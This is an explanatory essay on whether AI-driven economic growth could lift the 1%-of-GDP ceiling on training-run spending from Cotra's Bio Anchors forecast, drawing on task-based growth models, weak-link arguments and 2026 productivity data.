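# AI-driven economic growth and the ceiling on AI training budgets

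## Training budgets and the ceiling set by the economy

Developers have improved AI models largely by training them with more computation. The computation that produces one model is called a training run, and most of its cost is chips, data centres and power. The most expensive run cost under a million dollars a decade ago and costs hundreds of millions in 2026. Forecasters who extend that growth over several decades need some point at which it slows. They commonly set a spending ceiling by assuming that nobody will put more than about 1% of a country's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything it produces in a year) into a single run.

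This kind of ceiling rises only when output does, so at historical growth rates it rises slowly. AI could speed this up by taking over enough work to make output grow faster. The same 1% of output would then pay for a larger training run, which may produce AI that raises output again. This cycle is the economic feedback loop. Its importance for forecasts depends on how strong each step is and how soon training budgets approach the ceiling.

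### Cotra's spending rule

The 1% ceiling goes back to *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* (Bio Anchors), a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

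She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, using biological comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. She then estimated when a developer could buy that much, based on trends in the price of computation, the efficiency of algorithms and the willingness to spend. Her best-guess inputs gave a 46% chance that a developer could afford the computation by 2050.

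The second half of Cotra's spending forecast needs a ceiling because it runs to 2100. Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, which required spending to double about every six months from 2020. If spending had kept doubling at that rate, a single run would have cost as much as a full year of US output by about 2032. Long before then, developers would have had to bid chips, electricity and engineers away from most other uses.

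Cotra therefore assumed that spending would grow more slowly, up to a cap. In her forecast, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending then doubles at a fixed interval until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, currently the United States. After that, spending grows only as fast as that GDP. She assumed GDP growth of 3% a year, close to the US average of the last few decades, and kept that rate fixed until 2100 regardless of AI's effect on the economy.

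That last assumption is consistent with her definition of transformative AI, even though an economy that doubles every two and a half years grows by about 32% a year. The model gives the date at which transformative AI becomes affordable, and growth could stay ordinary until then. The assumption does rule out earlier, weaker AI speeding up growth enough to bring that date forward.

Cotra's doubling time for training spending is cited as both 2 and 2.5 years, but 2.5 better represents her forecast. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the passages behind both figures. Cotra argued that an AI company could spend about $100 billion on a final training run by 2040, and that reaching this from $1 billion in 2025 implied a doubling time of "about two years", which is 2.3 rounded down. Her best-guess model uses 2.5, and she confirmed to Hadshar that it made sense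 to read this as the doubling time from 2025 onwards.

Cotra derived the $100 billion from the finances of large technology companies. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash and a market value roughly ten times as large. She thought such a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project this lucrative, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She then divided the project budget by a number between 2 and 10 to estimate spending on the final training run, because the budget also has to cover salaries, data and smaller experiments.

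Cotra based the ceiling on the cost of government megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years, or roughly 0.3% a year. The Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years, or roughly 0.9% a year. Transformative AI would be worth more than either, so Cotra rounded up to 1% a year for five years. If the whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, the run can cost 1% of a single year's GDP.

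This is weak evidence for a number that applies for most of a century, and Cotra presented it as an assumption. Both precedents were state projects under wartime or Cold War pressure, whereas a company has to persuade lenders and shareholders. But private investment booms have been larger. A rough table by the investor Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, puts American railroad spending at 6% of GDP at its peak, though that was a whole industry and not one project. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* still uses the megaproject comparison, defining a national AI project partly by compute investment reaching the share of GDP that Manhattan or Apollo took at their peaks. The exact percentage has a limited effect on timing. While spending is doubling every 2 to 2.5 years, it would reach a 2% ceiling only two or three years later than a 1% ceiling.

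An early reader of the report asked why the ceiling should follow one country's GDP when the companies involved are multinationals that depend on the world economy. Cotra replied that she had considered using gross world product (GWP, the same measure for the whole world), but each time she wanted to lower the percentage, because coordination across the world would probably be weaker than within something the size of a nation. She added that GDP offered more historical reference points. The reader estimated the difference at two or three doublings at most, or four to six years of spending growth. Cotra agreed that there was room for a better method, which would calculate how much a profit-seeking company should invest based on the surplus a transformative model creates and the share the company could keep.

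### When the ceiling binds

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) put 1% of US GDP, the ceiling used here, at $233 billion in 2021. At 3% annual growth, the ceiling is about $260 billion in 2025, or 260 times the cost of Cotra's billion-dollar run. If spending doubles every two years, it reaches the rising ceiling in 2042, at around $440 billion. A doubling time of 2.5 years delays this to 2047, when the ceiling is around $510 billion.

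Under Cotra's rule, faster economic growth does not raise training budgets until spending reaches the ceiling, because before then spending doubles on a schedule that doesn't depend on GDP. If GDP grew at 10% a year from 2025, spending that doubles every two years would reach the ceiling in 2047 instead of 2042.

Other forecasters have doubted that spending would reach the ceiling at all. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which about thirty superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, answered questions similar to Cotra's inputs. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and their forecasts for later years imply that spending would double every 8.4 years. On these forecasts, spending would not reach the ceiling until the 2190s. When Hadshar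 put these and the superforecasters' other inputs into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Slower spending growth accounted for more of that shift than any other input.

The superforecasters' spending forecast proved too low almost at once. OpenAI's GPT-4, published in March 2023, cost about $40 million to train by one careful estimate, more than the median forecast for the end of 2024. Many of the forecasters had applied a modest multiplier to the costs at the time. A few had allowed for much larger increases, and one forecast included the possibility of an "AI-driven economic explosion" that would make almost unlimited resources available for AI, which is the most extreme form of the feedback loop.

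### The growth identity

Judging the value of a higher ceiling requires comparing it with the other ways to get more out of a training run. The usual measure is effective compute, which is the physical computation in the run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As an example, Cotra used a study of image classifiers, which found that by 2019 researchers could match the performance of a well-known 2012 model with 1/44 of the computation. On that task, a 2019 run therefore provided 44 times as much effective compute as a 2012 run of the same size.

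Effective compute is a product:

E = A × H × D, and D = s × Y

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, H is computation per dollar, and D is the number of dollars spent on the run. D is in turn a share s of output Y. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add:

growth of E = growth of A + growth of H + growth of s + growth of Y

The addition is exact if one measures growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, two OOMs are a factor of a hundred, and a doubling is about 0.3 OOM.

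Cotra, for example, assumed that after 2025 the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, which contributes 0.12 OOM a year. She had the computation needed for a given result halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the biological comparison; a halving time of three years contributes 0.10. Spending that doubles every 2.5 years adds another 0.12, for a total of 0.34 OOM a year. Once spending reaches the ceiling, it grows only as fast as output, so its contribution falls to 0.013 and the total to 0.23.

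Training budgets can grow because the share s rises or because the ceiling rises, and the two are easy to confuse. If investors are willing, s can rise even if AI has no effect on the economy, but only so far. At Cotra's starting point in 2025, it was about 2.4 OOMs below 1%. The ceiling rises with Y, which has no such limit but normally grows slowly. Cotra allowed for AI companies becoming a larger part of the economy as AI progressed, and gave this as a reason to expect bigger budgets, but she did not allow for the economy itself growing faster.

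The table gives the effect of different growth rates on the ceiling over 20 years.

| Output growth per year | Ceiling after 20 years | Increase in OOMs | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.8 times higher | 0.26 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 6.7 times higher | 0.83 | 0.041 |
| 30% | 190 times higher | 2.28 | 0.114 |

US GDP is now about $31 trillion, so a ceiling of 1% of GDP is about $310 billion. Twenty years of 3% annual growth would raise the ceiling to $560 billion, and twenty years of 10% growth would raise it to $2.1 trillion. With 30% growth it would reach $59 trillion, nearly twice what the US economy produces in a year today. At that rate, the rising ceiling would add almost as much to effective compute each year as cheaper hardware does.

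Faster economic growth would meaningfully increase effective compute, but the gain is large only if growth is far outside modern experience. If spending is already at the ceiling and the other factors grow at Cotra's rates, twenty years of 10% growth yield 0.57 OOM more effective compute than twenty years of 3% growth. The slower economy would need another two and a half years to reach the same level. At 30% growth, the difference is 2.0 OOMs, or almost nine years.

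They shrink further if algorithms improve faster than Cotra expected, as they have so far. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation but expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, while the research group Epoch AI estimated 200%. Growth of 200% is a tripling each year, or 0.48 OOM. Combined with a 3.6-fold annual increase in physical computation, this has made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year. If algorithms kept improving at that pace after spending reached the ceiling, the nine years would become a little over three, and the two and a half years would become less than one.

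A and H may not keep growing at this pace, because their growth comes from research, which has diminishing returns. People tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more effort, and a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the chip industry, which has needed ever more researchers to maintain the pace of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). If algorithmic progress slows for this reason, money for computation becomes more important again.

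### Training costs in 2026

How far the largest runs are from 1% of GDP depends heavily on which costs one counts. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of GPT-4 in two ways. The first counts energy and only the value the chips lost during the run, since they remain useful afterwards. This amortised cost was $40 million. The second counts the full purchase price of the hardware, which was about $800 million. The amortised cost is the better guide to whether a model can pay for itself over time, while the purchase price is more relevant to who can raise the money to begin with.

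Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's amortised cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. That makes it about $400 million, or 0.0013% of US GDP. It would have to grow almost 800-fold, or 2.9 orders of magnitude, to reach the ceiling. This measure is the closest to Cotra's, since she priced the final run's computation at rental rates. Her forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was therefore too high by a factor of two or three, but it was much closer than the superforecasters' $35 million.

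If the purchase price of hardware is still about twenty times its amortised cost, the hardware used for the largest training run of 2026 cost around $8 billion. That would be 0.026% of GDP, 1.6 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. This estimate is rough because the ratio varies considerably with the length of the run.

Tunguz puts spending on all AI infrastructure at 1.6% of US GDP, already above the 1% that Cotra allowed for a single training run. But several companies share that spending, and each divides its chips between training, experiments and serving customers. A single run could use a much larger part of the total even if the total didn't grow, which is another way for the run's share of GDP to rise before the size of the economy becomes a limit.

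Amortised training costs have been growing much faster than the doubling every 2.5 years that Cotra assumed from 2025. Cottier and colleagues found that they had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027. If costs keep growing at that rate from $400 million, the largest run will pass 1% of US GDP in about 2034, or in about 2036 at the somewhat slower pace since GPT-4. Such extrapolations vary widely. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI estimated 2032 by extending the trend across all the systems in its dataset. Its best guess after allowing for a slowdown was 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062.

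The earliest date, 2028, comes from the January 2026 draft by Davidson and colleagues, four economists and AI researchers. They report that the "all-in cost" of building a frontier model has grown about tenfold every two years for six years. If that continued, one model would cost more than 1% of US GDP in 2028. They thought such growth was unlikely to continue unless AI progress raised total output, and with it the resources available for AI investment.

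Their projection implies that a frontier model costs about 0.1% of GDP in 2026, or some $30 billion. This is around 75 times the amortised estimate, so the all-in figure must include far more than the use of chips during one run. The all-in cost would reach 1% of GDP in 2028, but Cotra's ceiling would not bind then, because she allowed 1% for the final run alone, within a project costing about five times as much. If the all-in cost grows tenfold every two years, it would reach 5% of GDP in 2029 or 2030. That is only a year or two later, but the project would need over a trillion dollars in additional financing.

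The draft's introduction uses the 2028 projection to motivate a model of how AI research and economic growth reinforce each other. The National Bureau of Economic Research later issued a version of the paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). Its abstract retains the idea that higher output finances further research but contains no date for passing 1% of GDP. The projection is best read as an illustration of how little time the recent trend has left at ordinary growth rates. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Bio Anchors, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, had already replaced the fixed ceiling with one that AI can raise.

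## How automation raises output, and where human labour limits it

AI can raise the ceiling on training budgets only if it first makes the economy produce more. Economists usually study this step with a task model, in which output comes from many different tasks, such as drafting contracts, laying bricks and nursing patients. Either people or machines do each task, and automation moves a task from people to machines. AI counts as a machine because firms get more of it by spending money on chips, power and software.

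A country that doubles its output can afford twice as many machines, but the extra output doesn't double its workforce. As long as people have to do some of the work, an economy that keeps adding machines runs short of people to work alongside them, and each extra machine adds less output than the one before.

If machines could do every task, this limit would disappear. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys the theory of that case. Output is then proportional to the number of machines, which grows as people reinvest output. If a machine produces output worth half its cost each year, 40% of output goes into new machines and 5% of machines wear out each year, output grows by 15% a year without any new inventions. If the machines also improve, the growth rate keeps rising.

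Most of the disagreement about AI and growth concerns the stage before that, when AI does some tasks and people do the rest.

### Automating a fifth of the work

For an economy in which all tasks matter equally, Trammell and Korinek give a formula equivalent to this one:

Y = [b × (M/b)^ρ + (1 − b) × (L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, b is the share of tasks that machines do, L is the number of workers, and M is the work machines supply, measured in equivalent workers. Each automated task gets M/b of machine work, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − b) workers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and the tasks that get the least work limit output.

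With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes simple enough to work by hand:

1/Y = b²/M + (1 − b)²/L

Suppose the workforce and initial output both equal 1, and AI takes over 20% of tasks, which it can do in unlimited quantity. M is then infinite, so the first term is zero. If the displaced workers do no other work, L falls to 0.8, 1/Y is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8, and output rises by 25%. If they all move to the remaining tasks, L stays at 1, 1/Y is 0.64, and output rises by about 56%.

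Today's ceiling of about $310 billion would rise to about $390 billion in the first case, an increase of 0.10 OOM, and to about $480 billion in the second, an increase of 0.19 OOM. Ordinary economic growth of 3% a year would produce the smaller increase in about seven and a half years and the larger in about fifteen. Both are small compared with other sources of AI progress. Under Cotra's assumptions, effective compute grows by 0.23 OOM a year once spending has reached the ceiling, so the higher ceiling would provide a one-time gain equal to five to ten months of progress.

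Unlimited AI labour also raises output barely more than plentiful AI labour does. If AI does only ten times as much of each automated task as people used to, output still rises by a factor of 1.52 when the displaced workers move to other tasks. An economy that spends its extra income on more AI labour for the same tasks therefore gains almost no further output, and the feedback loop in which higher output funds more growth stalls.

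If the elasticity is one, there is no limit. Each tenfold increase in AI labour on a fifth of the tasks raises output by 58%, or 0.2 OOM, however much AI labour there already is. A millionfold increase would raise output about 16 times. How far automation can raise output depends heavily on whether the true elasticity is close to one or well below it.

### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold output down "weak links". His example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) is that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. In a comparison quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he points out that a person at an ordinary desk now has roughly 100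 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much weak links limit output. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. One review of estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour in the whole economy finds an average of 0.3, and recent studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, because the figures also reflect firms automating more tasks when labour becomes expensive.

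They also look at the share of American business income that goes to computers. This share has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The price of computing power fell faster than firms found uses for it, as we would expect if the elasticity is below one. We think this is good evidence about machines that get better at tasks they already do, but weaker evidence about AI that takes over tasks no computer could do before.

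With an elasticity of 0.3, very large advances in AI have small effects on output. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited productivity in everything software does would raise GDP by less than 1%. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, and that this work earns a third of GDP. Unlimited productivity in all of it would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

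The second figure assumes that the displaced workers, who earned half of all labour income, stay idle and that firms add no buildings or equipment. The same formula gives larger gains without those assumptions. The table assumes that the remaining two thirds of GDP is split equally between other labour and capital, and that people who move to other work are as productive as those already doing it.

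| After AI takes over all cognitive work | Output, elasticity 0.3 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Rise in the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 0.08–0.18 OOM |
| Displaced workers move to other tasks | 1.5 times | 2 times | 0.17–0.30 OOM |
| They move, and capital grows in step with output | 2.7 times | 4 times | 0.43–0.60 OOM |

The last row includes the feedback from higher output paying for extra capital. Its gains are more than double those in the first row in both columns, but they are still finite and one-off. Even the largest gain in the table would raise the ceiling from $310 billion today to about $1.2 trillion.

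History offers some support for the view that the least productive tasks limit total output. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet growth did not accelerate over that period. Most of the benefit of better machines came from using them for more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had improved as they did but never spread beyond the tasks they did in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) would have disappeared.

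These estimates depend on a rough measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines did in each period. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, then for private business their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The broad conclusion still seems plausible to us, since it follows from any elasticity well below one, but the 87% figure deserves little weight.

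Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, letting automation speed up the research that produces more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at the historical pace of private business. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than on the old trend, which adds 0.05 OOM to the ceiling. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those of the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

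### Where the displaced workers go

The simple formula assumes that people move immediately from automated tasks to the remaining ones. This assumption matters most when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, automating a fifth of all tasks raises output by 10% if the displaced workers stay idle and by 38% if they move, so the move accounts for most of the 38% gain.

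Displaced workers may take years to move into new occupations. Accountants cannot become electricians or nurses in a few months, and some will never want to. Trammell and Korinek point out that some occupations require skills that displaced workers cannot acquire at all. Wages in those occupations then rise while other workers lose out. Slow retraining would postpone the gain in output without reducing its eventual size. But if AI takes over occupations faster than people can retrain, some workers will always be between jobs, and output will stay below what the formula gives.

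Physical work is a more lasting limit, because software alone cannot do it. AI that could do every remote job would still need robots or people to wire buildings and install machines. A shortage of both can slow the construction of chip factories and data centres, which in turn slows the conversion of output into compute. People may also prefer a human for some tasks. Jones and Tonetti mention running a kindergarten class, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and playing professional sport.

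If 5% of tasks always need people, output per worker has a permanent limit. At an elasticity of 0.3, perfect automation of the other 95% would multiply output by 3.6 if the displaced workers did no other work, and by about 72 if all of them could do the remaining tasks. The ceiling on a training run would rise by 0.56 OOM in the first case and 1.9 OOM in the second. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year.

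However, care work and sport may matter less for training budgets than for GDP. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without help, but people are still needed to produce what consumers want. Consumption then grows slowly, while the stock of machines can still grow quickly. If machines can make chips and power stations unaided, computation could become abundant even while kindergartens still need teachers. A training budget ceiling fixed at 1% of GDP could then fail to reflect much of the increase in available compute. Making chips unaided would require automating the whole chain from mines to chip factories, which includes much physical work.

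New kinds of work appear over time, such as web development, which didn't exist in 1950. Trammell and Korinek warn that extrapolating from today's list of tasks may therefore understate how far off full automation is. They also think this effect has a limit, because people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do any new task as soon as someone thought of it.

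### How fast automation would have to go

So far the automated share has been fixed, apart from the simulations. If it keeps rising, weak links slow growth without necessarily stopping it. With plentiful machines, and displaced workers who move, output is

Y = L × (1/(1 − b))^(1/(1 − σ))

Growth then depends on how fast the human share of tasks, 1 − b, shrinks. With an elasticity of 0.3 and a constant workforce, output grows by 3% a year if machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. That is close to the historical pace that Jones and Tonetti estimate. Growth of 10% a year requires taking over 6.5% a year, and growth of 30% requires 17%. Growth is steady if this fraction stays constant and accelerates if it rises, and neither requires the human share to reach zero.

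The main reply to the labour objection comes from Davidson and colleagues, who find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising, if task automation advances fast enough. The elasticity need not be high at every stage, and people could remain essential for a long time. However, the lower the elasticity, the faster automation must advance.

Wider automation also requires more machines. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) applies the same kind of task model to AI research. When AI labour is scarce, spreading it over more tasks leaves too little for each. For example, if AI can supply exactly as much work as the human workforce, output at most doubles, and automating more than half of the tasks adds nothing. When AI labour is plentiful but can do only some of the tasks, human labour still limits output. A developer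 therefore needs computation both to run AI workers and to train better ones, and a larger training budget meets only the second need.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether automation will go fast enough. Growth of 30% a year at an elasticity of 0.3 would require automating tasks about four times as fast as Jones and Tonetti find in the computer industry, which, along with software, is the fastest case in their data. But those rates come from machines that people designed for particular jobs. A general AI system could take over many tasks at about the same time, and we can't estimate how many from the historical record.

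In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between economists and AI companies largely to their views on bottlenecks. Disagreement about the timing of automation also contributes. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, a little above the figure in their March 2026 draft, but expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will happen earlier than they assume. Both rates are far above today's growth, but a decade at 13% would raise the ceiling on training budgets by 0.53 orders of magnitude, while a decade at 30% would raise it by 1.14.

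### Automating production and automating research

AI can raise output by doing the economy's ordinary work or by doing the research that makes this work more productive. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is the more reliable route to fast growth. Once machines can replace people throughout production, building more machines no longer requires more people, so output can grow quickly even if research continues as before.

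Scarce land and minerals would slow growth from automation, though probably not by much at first. Natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income. In one model in the survey, machines replace labour and the resource share stays at 5%, which makes the long-run growth rate twenty times the rate of technological progress. Progress of 1% a year would then give growth of 20%, compared with about 1.5% when capital earns a third of income and the population is constant. If resources became much harder to replace as the economy expanded, their share would rise and growth would eventually slow.

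Automating only research has less certain effects, because the economy still needs workers to put better technology to use, and ideas get harder to find. Under a common estimate of how quickly returns to research diminish, fully automating research raises long-run productivity growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1% a year, productivity growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

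The years just after automation could look very different from this long run. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Even a temporary surge in research could be enough to produce machines that automate production, which is the more reliable route to faster growth. The returns to research may also diminish more slowly for chips and software than for the economy as a whole, which would make it more likely that AI research can sustain its own acceleration.

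*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares the two extremes by simulating an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in 1,000 runs with different assumptions. In "Tool World", AI helps human researchers but never replaces a worker. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any job in production or research, and firms can create more of them by buying computation. Growth averages 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. The median gap is 2.6 percentage points, lower than the mean gap of 3.8, because a few runs with extremely fast growth pull up the mean.

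By 2045, Agent World's GDP is on average 3.6 times Tool World's, which would raise the ceiling by about 0.55 OOM. The median gap, compounded over twenty years on top of 2% growth, makes the economy only about 1.65 times larger and raises the ceiling by 0.22 OOM.

The simulation does not test the labour objection, because its assumptions already determine the answer. In Agent World, an AI worker is a perfect substitute for a human worker and does the work of one to ten people. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one. The simulation also assumes that displaced workers find new jobs immediately and that developers have made AI safe and aligned with human aims. Sytsma presents the two worlds as boundary cases and acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower if AI and human labour were complements.

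Agent World helps identify what limits growth once labour no longer does. It models a version of the feedback loop, in which part of output buys computation, computation runs AI workers, and these workers add to output. The share of GDP invested in computing hardware, which ranges from 0.3% to 10% across runs, is one of the strongest predictors of the gap between the two worlds. How many AI workers a given amount of computation can support matters more, but Sytsma has no direct evidence for that number and varies it by a factor of a thousand.

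## Measured effects of AI on output so far

AI can add to a country's output in two ways, with very different consequences for training budgets. Building a data centre adds to GDP only during construction, as building a hotel would. AI can also raise productivity. If it lets an accounting firm handle more clients with the same staff, the extra output recurs every year and can help pay for later training runs.

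Four years after the launch of ChatGPT, the first effect is easy to find but the second is not. People often cite this as an objection to the economic feedback loop, because if AI hardly raises output, it hardly raises the ceiling on training budgets either.

### Spending on data centres

US companies now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated how much larger this spending has made the economy. He took the spending above its 2015–2022 trend, which reached 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, and entered it into the economic model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting.

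GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been. The gain was small mainly because American companies buy most of the equipment abroad. Furman assumes that imports make up 75% of the extra spending, so about one percentage point of the 1.3 adds to the output of other countries. In the model, the Federal Reserve also responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which holds back investment in housing and other sectors.

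Adding the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6% of GDP. This part could vanish quickly. In Furman's simulation, if construction fell back to trend and the share price gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after.

The simulation covers only demand, so Furman's 0.3% figure is not evidence about whether AI makes workers more productive. He left out any productivity gains from AI, which he thinks are beginning to appear but calls "debatable and not large".

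Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates a larger investment effect, about 1.3 percentage points of recent US growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). Imports may explain most of the difference. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) shows investment by the five largest spenders rising from 1.2% of US GDP in 2025 to a forecast 2.4% in 2026. Counting that whole increase as American output, without subtracting imports, would give about 1.2 points.

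Even the larger figure, Furman's 0.3%, would raise the ceiling of about $310 billion by only $0.9 billion. Companies are spending about $400 billion a year above trend to produce that increase.

### Productivity in the official statistics

Lasting gains from AI should eventually raise labour productivity, or output per hour worked. In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that it was 2.4% higher in US businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This figure, published on 8 December, revises the 2.1% in the bureau's earlier *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

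In the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. GDP rose at a rate of 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), while hours worked did not rise. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the productivity surge could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in a fast-growing economy, but warns that quarterly productivity is volatile. In the previous quarter, it grew at a rate of 2.1%.

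Longer-run productivity data give a rough upper limit on AI's effect. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. If AI were responsible for the entire difference and sustained it for a decade, output would end up about 8% higher and the ceiling on training budgets about $26 billion higher. But the period of faster growth begins three years before ChatGPT, and 2.3% is close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four Federal Reserve economists, concludes that the pickup probably reflects factors older than generative AI, whose effect on total productivity still looks small.

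These statistics are good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but they cannot isolate a modest effect. Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment for each worker or put off hiring. An AI effect of 0.1 percentage points a year would be too small to detect, since a single recent revision changed the annual figure by 0.3 points.

Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than 80% said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

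New technologies have brought this kind of delay before. In the "productivity J-curve", which the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026) applies to AI, companies first spend money and working time on retraining staff and reorganising. Much of this is investment, but the statistics count it as a cost, so measured productivity can stall or fall before it rises. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who proposed the curve, thinks a doubling of productivity growth in 2025 marked the start of the rise, or "harvest phase".

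Growth of 2.4% over the latest year is compatible with his view, but it would also be unremarkable without AI. There is room for later gains, since Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing quickly but that most companies use AI lightly or not at all. Weak links, the tasks that still need people, could keep the effects small even after adoption is complete. AI may also be improving fastest at work that makes up little of the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows that models could get better at AI research without getting much better at other valuable work.

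### Output that GDP may miss

Another possible explanation is that AI has already raised output but the statistics don't show it. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI computation rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or by more than 140% a year. The paper then examines how much more AI each dollar bought.

For models in use, they tracked the cheapest available price at each level of benchmark performance. The price per word fragment fell by about 97% a year. Responses also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell by 94% a year, and a dollar bought about 16 times as much each year. Because spending also grew, the output of models in use rose about 39-fold a year. The gain was smaller for training, where they assume efficiency triples each year. They find that the combined AI output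 grew by more than 2,000% a year.

Little of this growth appears in GDP. Official price indices rarely adjust for quality improvements anywhere near this fast, and when a company buys AI to make something else, GDP counts only the final product. In a companion policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics* (2026), Korinek and McKelvey propose separate accounts for the AI sector and estimate that the sector's GDP was about $250 billion in 2025.

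The adjustment is very sensitive to which year's prices one uses. The newsletter Import AI quotes Korinek and McKelvey's growth figure for 2025 as 2,271%, or nearly 24-fold. If statisticians counted all AI computation as final output, this increase would add about 7 percentage points to US growth in 2025 at 2024 prices, but about 0.7 at 2025 prices. The second figure is smaller because 2024's AI output was worth only $9 billion at 2025 prices. Korinek and McKelvey also acknowledge that better benchmark scores may not translate into economic value, and that they had to assume an equal split of computation between training and use.

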